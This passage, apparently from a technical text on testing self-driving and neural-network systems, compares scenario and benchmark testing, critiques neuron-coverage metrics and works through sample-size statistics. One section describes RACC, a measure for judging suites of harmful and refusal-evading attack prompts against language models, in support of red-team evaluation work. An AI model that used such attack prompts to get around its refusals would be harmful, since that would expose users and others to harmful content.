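The 65.5% failure rate covers all 330 combinations of distance and starting speed tested at yield signs, so it depends on which distances the testers chose. If they had continued in five-metre steps to 80 metres, InterFuser would probably have passed nearly all the extra tests, and the rate would have fallen to about 38%. Most of the failures were breaches of the rule that two vehicles must not be in the junction at once, and collisions occurred only when the arriving vehicle started within 2.5 metres of the junction.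 The result is strong evidence that InterFuser does not yield, but it is not an estimate of how often InterFuser would crash.

Conventional driving systems share this fault with end-to-end neural networks. The four conventional systems tested, Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of the Carla and LGSVL simulators, had transition failures in 47.5% to 61.2% of their yield-sign tests.

MILE's merging tests show why random traffic can miss such faults. Starting from rest, MILE waited when the arriving vehicle was 7.5 metres away and merged safely when it was 12.5 metres away. At 10 metres, it ran into the arriving vehicle in all five runs for every position of the stationary vehicle except right at the merge point. The dangerous range is therefore less than five metres wide. The critical tests found merging collisions for all four systems, while the benchmarks found only one, by MILE.

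Much of the benchmark testing also covered hazards that revealed little. A patch of damaged road appeared 404 times, and no system had an accident there. One of the ten kinds of hazard, passing a stationary vehicle while another approaches from the opposite direction, appeared in none of the four benchmarks.

Li and colleagues examined 104 accidents that the benchmarks recorded in ordinary traffic and blamed other vehicles for 25. Of the remaining 79, Transfuser caused 37 and each of the other systems caused 14. Transfuser still came second in every benchmark because the score counts accidents regardless of fault and combines them with progress along the route. LMDrive's 14 accidents are worse than they look because it completed only about a quarter to a half of its route distance on three of the benchmarks for which the figures are clear.

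Li and colleagues cite figures from other research groups that support their point about fault. In one analysis, other vehicles caused 151 of the 192 accidents generated by AV-Fuzzer, a tool that searches for dangerous traffic situations. For DriveFuzz, a similar tool, other vehicles caused 10 of 31. An accident count can therefore be a poor measure of a driving system, but these figures are not a comparison of critical-configuration tests with broad ones.

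### Faults that the critical tests missed

In the critical test at traffic lights, the light turns yellow just as the car reaches the junction. It stays yellow for three seconds, and the cross traffic gets a green light two seconds later. The car may therefore go if it can enter the junction within three seconds and leave within five. InterFuser went every time and failed only two of 30 tests, both times when a stationary vehicle near the exit slowed it as it left. MILE also crossed safely in most of its tests.

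Li and colleagues then looked more closely and found that both systems also drove into the junction when the light was already red. The systems' good results on yellow lights may have come from ignoring the light. The test could not distinguish a car that correctly judged it had time to cross from one that would have crossed anyway.

The benchmarks directly recorded MILE running up to 1.71 red lights per kilometre and InterFuser running between 0.11 and 0.69, depending on the benchmark. In most cases the light had been red for a while, so whether to stop was not a close decision.

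InterFuser did respond to some red lights. On the benchmarks it often stopped in the middle of the road, well before the junction, and waited through several changes of the lights. This was the main reason it ran out of time on 31 of the 120 routes. The critical tests started the car less than two metres from the junction, so they could not show how it behaved on the approach.

The critical tests omitted several ordinary driving tasks. They included no stop signs, although Transfuser ran through as many as 1.54 stop signs per kilometre. The four situations they covered also did not include following another vehicle, and Transfuser caused 15 collisions while doing this on a single benchmark.

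For the delivery vehicle, the most important omission would be pedestrians, who did not appear in the critical tests. One benchmark made a pedestrian run into the road at 116 places. MILE had 55 collisions, InterFuser four and Transfuser two. Li and colleagues caution that such accidents are hard to avoid completely, because the simulated pedestrian keeps moving and can run into the side of the car. That can explain only some of MILE's collisions, since the other two systems faced the same hazard and seldom hit anyone. MILE drove somewhat faster than they did, but it could stop from 5 m/s in about 2.4 metres, and the pedestrian started at least 12 metres ahead.

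This omission comes from the list of situations, not the method. A team can also calculate critical configurations for pedestrians, as the delivery team did for its stopping requirement. But it has to think of the situation first, whereas the benchmarks exposed the red-light fault when no one suspected it.

### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Testers often concentrate on the worst cases because they expect a system that can handle those to handle easier ones as well. This expectation, called monotonicity, can save a great many tests. In the earlier example, a car starting at 5 m/s needed the arriving vehicle to be 39 metres away and the stationary one 10.5 metres away. From 4 m/s, the distances were 43.5 and 9.6 metres. If monotonicity held, passing the hardest test at both speeds would cover every starting speed in between, as long as the arriving vehicle was at least 43.5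 metres away and the stationary one at least 10.5 metres away.

Five of the eight systems in the follow-up study broke this rule by passing a hard test but failing an easier one. All four end-to-end systems did so, in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the affected situations. Apollo was the only conventional system to do so, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests.

In one set of runs, Transfuser merged from 4 m/s with the arriving vehicle 20 metres away. When the stationary vehicle was 400 metres ahead, all five runs were safe. At 440 metres, which should have been easier, all five ended in a collision, and at 480 metres all five were safe again. The merge succeeded each time, but at 440 metres the arriving vehicle, which Transfuser was also driving, then failed to follow the merging vehicle safely.

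A likely explanation is that the difficulty ranking considers only distances and speeds, while the network responds to images and other sensor data. Moving the stationary vehicle 40 metres also changes its surroundings. Other results fit this explanation. In earlier tests, some systems passed in one place but failed after Li and colleagues rotated the whole arrangement of vehicles on the map, although the distances and speeds were unchanged. In another test, LMDrive merged ahead of a vehicle 35 metres away but waited when Li and colleagues added a second vehicle behind it, at 45 metres. The second vehicle should not have affected whether the car could merge ahead of the first.

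The delivery team has the same problem. It places each fully visible person at the shortest distance at which the stopping requirement applies, about 12 metres on a dry road at top speed. That distance is hardest for the brakes but perhaps not for the camera network. A person 24 metres away appears half as tall in the image, so the network might detect someone at 12 metres and miss the same person at 24. The team therefore needs tests at several distances, including some that leave ample room to brake.

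Failures like these are less common than transition failures but harder to find, because a tester could not have calculated that 440 metres was a distance to test. For transition failures, a tester can calculate roughly where the choice between waiting and going becomes difficult and test closely around that point.

### Tests that start in the middle of a manoeuvre

Testers can also save effort by treating one long test as many short ones. A car that brakes from 10 m/s at a constant 5 m/s² stops in 10 metres. After 3.6 metres, its speed is 8 m/s and it has 6.4 metres left, the same distance it would need to stop in a new test that started at 8 m/s. Passing the first test therefore seems to cover the new one, along with tests that start from any other state on the braking curve.

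This works only if the system behaves the same way from a given point whether it drove there or started there. Only one of the eight systems, LGSVL's autopilot, braked consistently. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when a test started it at 27.5 m/s than when it had already slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. For Autoware the difference was 22 metres. None of the eight was consistent when accelerating.

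With Carla's built-in autopilot, such an inconsistency led to a collision. The car approached a yield-sign junction at 5 m/s, 11 metres from the area shared with the other route, while the arriving vehicle was 27.6 metres away. The car accelerated, went first and stopped safely behind the vehicle ahead. Partway through, it was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the arriving vehicle was 20.75 metres away. When Li and colleagues started a new test from that moment, the car accelerated less and collided with the arriving vehicle in the junction.

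Part of the problem may be that the testers described the state by position and speed, which leave out how hard a car is already braking or accelerating. Two situations that look identical in the test plan may therefore differ inside the driving system. A fuller description might remove some of the inconsistency. The collision might also never happen on a road, because a car that had driven to that point would already be accelerating harder. Where possible, a team should let the vehicle drive into the critical situation, as the delivery team does by starting its parked-van test 40 metres before the van. If a failure occurs only after an artificial start, the team should check whether the vehicle could ever reach that state by driving.

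These failures are relevant to Sifakis's 2026 view that no meaningful coverage criteria yet exist for such systems. With a meaningful criterion, more varied tests would justify correspondingly more confidence. But if a system can pass a hard test and fail an easier one, or pass starting from one state and fail starting from the next, each result supports few conclusions about untested situations.

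Apart from systems that could not handle a situation at all, most failures in the experiments occurred near the change from waiting to going, where testers had used the calculation to choose their tests. The calculation was therefore useful for finding faults, but passing the tests near that boundary did not prove that a system was safe in other situations.

### The case for broad testing

Because monotonicity can fail, a system that handles hard situations may still fail in easier ones, so ordinary situations need their own tests. There are far too many of them to derive each test from a specification. A large and varied sample of ordinary driving is probably the most efficient way to cover them.

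Long drives also avoid artificial starts, because the car reaches every situation by driving there. They can reveal faults that build up over a route, such as InterFuser's repeated waits at traffic lights, and they don't require testers to calculate in advance what the car can do.

Broad testing can also estimate how often a system will fail in use, which critical tests cannot do because they deliberately overrepresent difficult cases. But the Leaderboard is not a representative sample of real driving, since its designers, according to Li and colleagues, did not base the frequency of its hazards on real traffic. Scores depend heavily on the mix of hazards. MILE scored 10.0 on one benchmark and 65.9 on another, and neither score measures how well it would drive in a particular city.

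Many criticisms of the Leaderboard concern its scoring, which a team could change without giving up broad testing. The team could run the same 125 kilometres and report each collision by situation and by fault. The report would show that Transfuser caused far more accidents in ordinary traffic than InterFuser, even though their scores were close. But better scoring would not make dangerous merges occur more often. To test more of them, the team would have to drive much farther or choose the traffic deliberately.

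Li and colleagues both developed critical-configuration testing and classified the benchmark accidents by hand, so a replication of their comparison by another group would be stronger evidence. They compared the faults each method found without adjusting for simulation time. The yield-sign tests alone required 1,650 short runs for InterFuser, while the benchmarks required 120 longer drives. The Leaderboard is also only one form of broad testing, and the study used an older version of it.

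Even so, the result does not depend on small differences in the numbers. The system that scored best on the benchmarks did not yield to other traffic, and two systems that did well in the critical traffic-light tests drove through red lights. Li and colleagues recommend testing both average and extreme situations. To follow this advice, the delivery team would run ordinary delivery rounds alongside its tests with people at critical distances.

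## Coverage measured inside the neural network

A network may respond to something that a list of distances and speeds leaves out. Since 2017, researchers have tried to measure coverage inside the network itself, counting neurons where software testers would count lines of code. Experiments have found little evidence that covering more neurons reveals more faults. The measures look more useful for spotting inputs that differ from the training data.

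Every input runs the same code, but different inputs activate different neurons. Pei and colleagues, who introduced neuron coverage, reasoned that each neuron tends to detect its own feature, so a neuron that no test activates suggests learned behaviour that the tests have not reached. They found some support for this in a 268-neuron network that recognises handwritten digits. Each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46.

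Their illustration of a hidden fault is less convincing. In it, a network sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one neuron for noses and another for red objects. It might classify a clown as a car, and ordinary tests would rarely reveal this because few pictures contain a red nose. But an ordinary face and a red car would activate the two neurons separately, so neuron coverage could reach 100% without a picture of a clown.

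### Full neuron coverage with a fault left over

A neuron counts as covered if at least one test x in the suite T pushes its output above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| ÷ number of neurons

A network of three neurons is enough to show what this can miss. Suppose the only input is the contrast c between a person's coat and the background, from −10 (much darker) to +10 (much lighter). The network should report a person whenever the contrast is more than 2 in either direction. Its neurons calculate

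a = max(0, c)

b = max(0, −c)

r = max(0, a + 0.4b − 2)

and it reports a person if r is above zero. The fault is the weight of 0.4, which should be 1.

| Contrast | a | b | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +7 | 7 | 0 | 5 | finds the person |
| −7 | 0 | 7 | 0.8 | finds the person |
| −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | misses the person |

With a threshold of zero, the first two tests activate all three neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%. Both tests pass, yet the network misses everyone whose coat has a contrast between −5 and −2. A tester guided by neuron coverage would have no reason to add the third test, because it activates only b, which the second test has already covered.

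### Finer measures

Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, compare several measures that ask for more than a single activation. For k-multisection coverage, testers record each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data and divide that range into k equal sections:

k-multisection coverage = sections that the tests reach ÷ (k × number of neurons)

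Suppose the small network's training data contain an empty street with a contrast of 0 and four people with contrasts of −10, −7, +5 and +10. The outputs of a and b then range from 0 to 10, and r ranges from 0 to 8. With k = 2, the tests at +7 and −7 still give 100% coverage. With k = 5, the same tests reach only 6 of 15 sections, or 40%. To fill the section of b between 2 and 4, the tester has to try a contrast between −4 and −2, which exposes the fault. But nobody could know in advance that two sections would be too few and five would be enough. In a large network, an image unrelated to coats might also fill the section.

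Boundary coverage looks outside the training range instead:

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their highest training output + neurons pushed below their lowest) ÷ (2 × number of neurons)

A related measure, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the first group and divides it by the number of neurons. Many neurons cannot output less than zero, and if training already took them to zero, no test can push them lower. Boundary coverage may therefore not be able to exceed 50%. In Usman and colleagues' figures for LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, strong activation coverage was 1.16% and boundary coverage was exactly half that, 0.58%, which fits this explanation. Neither measure would help with the faulty coat detector, because a contrast of −4 is well inside the training range.

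Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC, the code criterion that checks each condition's separate effect on a decision. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as conditions. A neuron's sign s is +1 if its weighted sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise. In the strictest variant, sign-sign coverage, two tests x₁ and x₂ cover neuron i and a neuron j in the next layer if

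- s(i, x₁) ≠ s(i, x₂),
- s(h, x₁) = s(h, x₂) for every other neuron h in the same layer as i, and
- s(j, x₁) ≠ s(j, x₂).

Coverage is the share of these neuron pairs that the test suite covers. In three other variants, a large change in value replaces the change of sign for one or both neurons.

Sign-sign coverage does not guarantee that the neuron that changed sign in one layer caused the sign change in the next, as an example from Sun and colleagues shows. A layer of three neurons outputs (0.4, 0, 0) for one test and (0, 2, 0) for another. Only the first neuron changes sign. A neuron in the next layer adds 2 times the first output, −7 times the second and 1 times the third, which gives 0.8 and then −14. Its sign changes, so the pair of neurons counts as covered. But the −14 comes entirely from the second neuron, which rose from 0 to 2 without changing sign. If the first neuron had stayed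 at 0.4, the sum would have been −13.2 and the sign would have changed anyway. This cannot happen in ordinary MC/DC, because a condition can only be true or false.

### Distance from the training data

Surprise adequacy measures how far an input lies from the training data in activation space, where each input's position is its activation trace, the list of outputs it produces from a chosen set of neurons. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe two versions, which Kim and colleagues proposed. One estimates how likely the trace is, given the training traces. The other uses distances:

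surprise = d₁ ÷ d₂

Here d₁ is the distance from the input's trace to the nearest training trace with the same predicted label, and d₂ is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one with a different label. To measure coverage, testers divide the range of surprise values into intervals and count how many the suite reaches.

In the coat detector, the trace is the pair of outputs from a and b. A person with a contrast of −4 has the trace (0, 4), and the network wrongly reports an empty street. The only training image with that label has the trace (0, 0), so d₁ is 4. The training image of a person nearest to (0, 0) has the trace (5, 0), so d₂ is 5 and the surprise is 0.8. For a person with a contrast of −8, whom the network detects, the surprise is 1 ÷ 7, or 0.14. A tester who looked at the most surprising inputs first would find the fault.

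However, surprise measures unfamiliarity rather than error. If the training data had included a person with a contrast of −4 whom the network never learned to detect, d₁ and the surprise would both be zero.

### How easily tests activate every neuron

Early results from Pei and colleagues in 2017 made high neuron coverage look hard to achieve. They tested three networks on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. They scaled the outputs within each layer to between 0 and 1, and counted a neuron as activated if its scaled output exceeded 0.75. All 10,000 test images together activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three networks.

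Later researchers found that a lower threshold makes the measure very easy to satisfy. Sun and colleagues showed that 25 random inputs can activate nearly all of a network's neurons (cited in Sekhon, 2019, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*). In Sekhon's experiments with a threshold of zero, two inputs gave 100% coverage of LeNet-1, the smallest of the digit networks, but many other inputs still caused errors.

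Usman and colleagues used the full standard test sets to measure how much the threshold matters. ResNet20 is a larger network that classifies small colour photographs.

| Threshold | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 86% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 67% | 14% |

ResNet20 looks like the most thoroughly tested of the three networks at a threshold of 0.5 and the least at 0.75. Results from different groups are also hard to compare. Pei and colleagues measured 57.7% coverage for LeNet-1 and Usman and colleagues measured 23.8%, both using a threshold of 0.75 and the same 10,000 images. The two groups used separately trained networks and apparently did not count the same neurons, since Pei and colleagues list 52 and Usman and colleagues' percentages correspond to 42.

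In another experiment, Usman and colleagues built suites of 800 images, each containing between one and ten of the digits. With a threshold of zero, a suite with a single digit reached 100% neuron coverage, so adding the other nine could not raise it. If the delivery vehicle's network behaved the same way, a suite containing only adults could score as well as one that also included children and wheelchair users.

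### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Pei and colleagues' program, DeepXplore, changes an image until several networks disagree about it, and can also try to activate new neurons. They ran it on 2,000 digit images three times, with and without the goal of activating new neurons. In the first run, adding this goal raised neuron coverage only from 69.4% to 70.6% and reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776. The other two runs showed the same pattern. Pei and colleagues considered this worthwhile because the images became more diverse, which could mean that they revealed more distinct faults. But they measured diversity by how much the pixels had changed, and larger changes do not necessarily reveal more faults.

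In a much larger 2019 study, Dong and colleagues trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each separately on three sets of adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network err. They compared coverage across the resulting 100 networks with robustness, meaning how well a network's answers withstand small changes to the input. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one robustness score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the other. Only strong neuron activation coverage correlated positively with robustness, and only weakly and in one of the two image collections. Adding images that raised coverage more did not improve robustness more.

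The first of these results is weaker evidence against neuron coverage than it may seem. Dong and colleagues applied the same test suite to many networks, and correlations across networks do not show whether a suite with higher coverage will find more faults in the one network a tester has.

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether raising neuron coverage helps to find faults. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) explains that the 2020 study added the goal of raising neuron coverage to an established method for generating adversarial images. The method became worse at fooling the network. If raising coverage led towards faults, the extra goal should have helped, although some loss is to be expected when a method has two goals.

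Yang and colleagues ran their own experiments on nine network designs and four image collections. They started with altered images that a network had misclassified and separated those that raised coverage from those that did not. Retraining on the first group did not produce significantly better networks than retraining on the second on any of 11 measures, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487, though a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Both groups contained only misclassified images, so the comparison concerns their value for repairing a network, not for finding its faults.

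They also compared DeepHunter, a program that uses coverage to choose which altered images to keep, with methods that calculate how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. These methods caused significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter (p < 0.001), but retraining on their images made the networks slightly worse on the faults that DeepHunter had found. A team that used only these methods could therefore miss some faults. This supports altering images in several ways, but not necessarily using coverage to choose which ones to keep.

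*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a 2025 survey, reviewed 89 papers and still lists how internal coverage relates to the aims of testing as an open problem. Researchers often assume that exploring more of a network's behaviour makes errors more likely to appear. That is plausible, but activating more neurons may be a poor way to explore behaviour.

### The case for internal measures

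Supporters can reply that the early evidence mostly discredits the simplest measure. Finer criteria are harder to satisfy. Sekhon proposed taking groups of three neurons, two in one layer and one in the next, and covering every on-off combination of each pair in the group. A guided search that produced 550 inputs reached 98.5% neuron coverage on average but only 31% on this measure. Usman and colleagues compared test suites with different numbers of digits, and the suite with all ten digits had the highest coverage in 11 of 14 settings.

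A measure that is hard to satisfy is not necessarily useful, though. Coverage by Sekhon's measure reached only 11.6% on LeNet-1 because nearly every input activated all the neurons, which made combinations with inactive neurons rare. Some combinations may be impossible, in which case no suite could reach 100%. Sekhon did find errors with 483 of the 550 inputs, but the search also targeted errors directly, so the new measure may not explain that result.

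Another proposal gives more weight to neurons that strongly influence the output. This would stop a suite from scoring well by activating thousands of neurons that hardly matter, but it does not help if the suite already activates every neuron. In the coat detector, the tests at +7 and −7 score 100% whatever the importance weights. Revealing the fault would require combining importance weighting with a finer measure, such as k-multisection coverage.

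A team could also combine internal measures with a list of situations. The delivery team's list ensures that the suite includes children, but it does not distinguish children in light coats from those in dark ones. If all the images of children produce similar activations, the team could look for images that produce different ones, which might reveal differences that nobody thought to list. The list would still be useful for finding a missing class of people, which neuron coverage can miss. Combining the two seems the most sensible way to use internal coverage in a test suite, although the experiments described here did not test it.

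The evidence is better for using internal measures to spot unfamiliar inputs. Usman and colleagues trained a digit network on data in which some images had a small white square in the corner, so that the network learned to read any digit with the square as a 7. On 1,000 ordinary test images, no neuron exceeded its training limits more than once. When they put the square on 100 of the images, at least one neuron did so about 65 times. The activations thus exposed a feature that nobody would have put on a list of digit types. Neuron coverage and the MC/DC measures did not rise when the squares were added.

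The delivery team could save images that cause unusual activations and test similar ones, or have the vehicle slow down when such activations occur. This would not detect every dangerous input. A bright square in a normally black corner is easy to detect this way, but a person in a dark coat may produce almost the same activations as an empty street. The coat detector misses a person at contrasts of both −2.5 and −4, but the surprise is only 0.5 at −2.5, compared with 0.8 at −4.

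### Safety-related directions in language models

Neuron coverage is even harder to interpret in large language models, because most neurons have little to do with any particular safety question. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures only the part of a model's internal state that varies between harmful requests. Its purpose is to judge suites of prompts that test whether a model will produce harmful content, including prompts designed to get around its refusals.

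They begin with a calibration set of 100 harmful requests, spread evenly across categories such as violence and harassment. For each request, they record the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, in four of its middle layers. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions in each layer along which these states vary most. Given a new prompt x with internal state h(x), the activation of direction j is

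fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where vⱼ is the direction and μ is the average state over the calibration set. Some of the directions have a recognisable meaning. The prompts that most strongly activated one of them were about weapons, and those for another were about self-harm.

RACC calculates six coverage figures from these activations. Three treat the directions separately. They measure the share of directions that some prompt activates above a threshold, the share that are ever among a prompt's two strongest, and the share of activation levels that the suite reaches. The other three concern combinations. One is close to pairwise coverage:

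pair coverage = pairs of directions that some prompt activates together ÷ all pairs

The 64 directions form 64 × 63 ÷ 2 = 2,016 pairs. For the last two figures, Wei and colleagues sort the calibration requests into 32 clusters, then count how many the suite reaches and how many contain a suite prompt far from the centre.

The researchers tested RACC on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. They added different kinds of prompts to a suite of harmful requests and compared the average change in RACC's six scores with the average change in five neuron-level measures. The table shows the results for ORBench, one of the two public collections of harmful requests they used.

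| Prompts added | RACC | Neuron-level measures |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases of requests already in the suite | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless requests | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Attack prompts that had succeeded | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The neuron-level measures rose most when the added prompts were irrelevant to the test. On the other collection, SorryBench, adding harmless requests raised them by 21.6% and RACC by 0.8%. When suites of 100 prompts covered ten categories of harm instead of two, the average RACC rose by 52% and the neuron-level average by 1%.

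Wei and colleagues then used the scores to choose prompts from a pool in which half were paraphrases or harmless requests. When they selected half of the SorryBench pool, RACC found 70% of the useful prompts and the neuron-level measures found 25%. The neuron-level measures did worse than random selection, which would have found about 50%. In a pool where 70% of the attack prompts had failed, selecting half with RACC found 110 successful attacks, compared with 89 for the neuron-level measures.

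The evidence that RACC scores successful attacks higher is less consistent than the evidence that it ignores harmless prompts. Wei and colleagues write that attacks raised the individual-direction figures more than ordinary harmful requests did in every setting, but their results for Vicuna often show the reverse. For example, with the default threshold on ORBench, the share of activated directions rose by 0.7% with attacks and by 4.9% with ordinary requests.

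RACC has some of the same problems as neuron coverage. On ORBench, the initial suite already activated all of Qwen's directions and all pairs of them, so neither coverage figure could rise. Harmless prompts can also add a lot of coverage. The prompt that added most to Vicuna's pair coverage was a question about protecting user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions and so covered 276 pairs, or 14% of the total.

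The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026 probably have. Testers also need access to a model's internal state, which companies with closed models seldom give outsiders.

The calibration set also limits what RACC can measure. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues built the set from only two categories of harm. Test suites about other harms then scored 25% lower on average than suites of the same size about those two. That is useful if the team has listed every harm it needs to test. But if the team has forgotten one, prompts about that harm will add little to the score, and testers who use RACC to choose prompts may leave them out.

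## How many tests each situation needs

Most coverage measures count an item, such as a street situation or a neuron, as covered after a single test. For a learned system, one pass is weak evidence because two tests of the same situation rarely present the same input. For example, a hidden child who steps out at night in rain may be tall or short and wear a light or dark coat. If the delivery vehicle's network misses half of such children, a single test has an even chance of passing. If it passes, the team would record the situation as covered with a pass rate of 100%.

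### How much a run of passes proves

If a system fails a fraction p of the tests in one situation, it passes n random tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the same expression that gives the chance of never meeting a rare situation. To rule out a failure rate of p or more at 95% confidence, the team needs enough tests to bring this probability down to 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 5%, the result is 58.4, so the team needs 59 passes without a failure. For low failure rates, n is close to 3 ÷ p. The 95% describes the test procedure rather than the vehicle. If the true failure rate were 5%, the vehicle would still pass all 59 tests by luck about one time in twenty.

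The acceptable failure rate depends partly on how often the situation occurs. In an earlier example, once in 100,000 trips, a person stepped out from behind a van on a wet night while the vehicle was at full speed. The company's 500 vehicles make 20,000 trips a day, so they would meet this situation about 73 times a year.

| Passes without a failure | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence | Failures a year the fleet could still have |
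|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% or more | 69 |
| 59 | 5% or more | 3.7 |
| 299 | 1% or more | 0.7 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more | 0.07 |

A system that passes 59 tests could still fail almost four times a year in this situation alone. Passing 2,995 tests lowers that limit to about one failure in 14 years.

The delivery team's first list had 100 situations, so at 59 tests each, the team needs 5,900 tests. But if the vehicle failed 5% of the time in every situation, it would still pass all 59 tests in about five of them by chance, and the team would wrongly clear those situations.

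To be 95% confident that it has not wrongly cleared any situation, the team can divide the 5% error among all 100, which leaves 0.05% for each:

ln 0.0005 ÷ ln 0.95 = 148.2

This requires 149 tests per situation, or 14,900 in total. The correction works even if results in different situations are related, for example because the same dark coat appears in several of them.

Arab and colleagues give a formula for a more demanding task, estimating the success rate in each cell (a combination of classes) to within a margin ε, with a probability of error δ:

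n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

If both are 5%, each cell needs 738 tests. This is much larger than 59 because the formula works for any failure rate and limits errors in both directions. The formula provides the guarantee for one cell at a time, not for every cell at once as Arab and colleagues state. To cover 100 cells jointly, δ must fall to 0.05%, which raises the number to 1,659 tests per cell. The 100% coverage in their own case study comes from only one simulation in each of 1,165 cells.

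### Which tests count as separate

These formulas assume that each test is an independent random draw from the situation as it occurs on the street. Simulated tests can easily break this assumption. If the team runs a deterministic simulator 59 times with the same settings, it gets the same result every time, so the runs count as only one test. Adding a little random noise may not help much. In Transfuser's inconsistent merging tests, all five runs at each distance ended the same way, so they provided little more information than a single run.

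Reusing parts across tests causes the same problem but is harder to notice. Suppose the team varies the child's speed and position in 59 tests but has only six models of children, and the network either always or never detects a given model. The team then has only six independent results, and if all six pass, it can rule out only failure rates of 39% or more.

The draws must also be representative of the situation. If a quarter of the children on the company's routes wear dark coats in winter, about a quarter of the simulated children should too. Learned systems sometimes fail easier cases even when they pass the hardest ones, so a team that tests with every child in a dark coat also needs random draws from the whole situation.

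Even if the tests are sampled perfectly, 2,995 simulated passes put an upper bound on the failure rate only in the simulator. To apply the result to real streets, the team has to repeat some of the tests with a real vehicle and check that the results agree with the simulated ones.

### When to stop testing

A team that decides when to stop testing by watching the results can make almost any system look good. Suppose a vehicle fails one test in ten. Its chance of passing 59 planned tests in a row is 0.2%. If the team instead keeps testing until it sees 59 consecutive passes, it will need about 5,000 tests on average, which a simulator may run in one night.

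Teams often extend a test run after seeing a failure, which raises the chance of accepting an unsafe vehicle. A plan that allows one failure in 93 tests can support the claim that the failure rate is below 5%, if the team sets those numbers in advance. Suppose the team instead plans 59 tests with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the run to 93. Across both stages, a vehicle with a 5% failure rate has a 7.5% chance of being accepted, instead of the intended 5%. The team can avoid this by fixing the number of tests and permitted failures in advance, or by using a sequential plan that accounts for every point at which it may stop.

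Retraining also restarts the count. If the vehicle fails test 59 and the team changes the network, the 58 earlier passes are evidence only about the old network.

The rule of no failures is cheap, but it rejects many good systems. A vehicle that fails 2.5% of the time is twice as good as a 5% limit requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing 59 tests in a row. Wiesbrock gives a formula that limits both kinds of mistake:

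n ≥ (a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² ÷ (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the rate the team expects. The numbers a and b come from the normal distribution and depend on the permitted chances of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one, respectively. In one example, p₀ is 5%, p is 2.5%, and the team permits a 20% chance of rejecting a good system (a = 0.842) and a 5% chance of accepting a bad one (b = 1.645). The team then needs about 385 tests and can allow about twelve failures.

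Arab and colleagues propose to stop testing each cell when its confidence interval is narrow enough. This can end testing too soon. With their recommended type of interval and a margin of 5 percentage points either way, a cell qualifies after 35 straight passes, when the interval for its failure rate still runs from zero to 9.9%. A team with a 5% limit on the failure rate should instead stop when the top of the interval falls below 5%.

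### Claims about a whole system

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. They treated each mile as a test. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars cause deaths at no more than the human rate, the cars would have to drive

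ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. This is the best case, and other claims need more.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
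| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figures in the last row give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries. They recommended other testing methods, pilot studies, and regulations that could adapt to the results.

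Other standards are stricter. Sifakis writes that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around one in 100 million hours, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee. Showing that a system meets this rate by operation alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 68 years for the delivery company's 500 vehicles running day and night.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, a distance that seemed out of reach in 2016 and is almost exactly the one in Kalra and Paddock's best case. But the best case requires that no deaths occurred, and Waymo's comparison doesn't show whether any did because it puts deaths and serious injuries in one category. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

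The evidence for that combined category, however, is strong. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A difference this large is much easier to establish than the 20% improvement in the table. Given the human rate, about 14 million miles without such a crash would have been enough to show that the cars were no worse.

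An independent study of roughly 50 million miles also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Kalra and Paddock's conclusion still holds for a company that wants proof before release, since Waymo gathered much of its evidence by operating a service.

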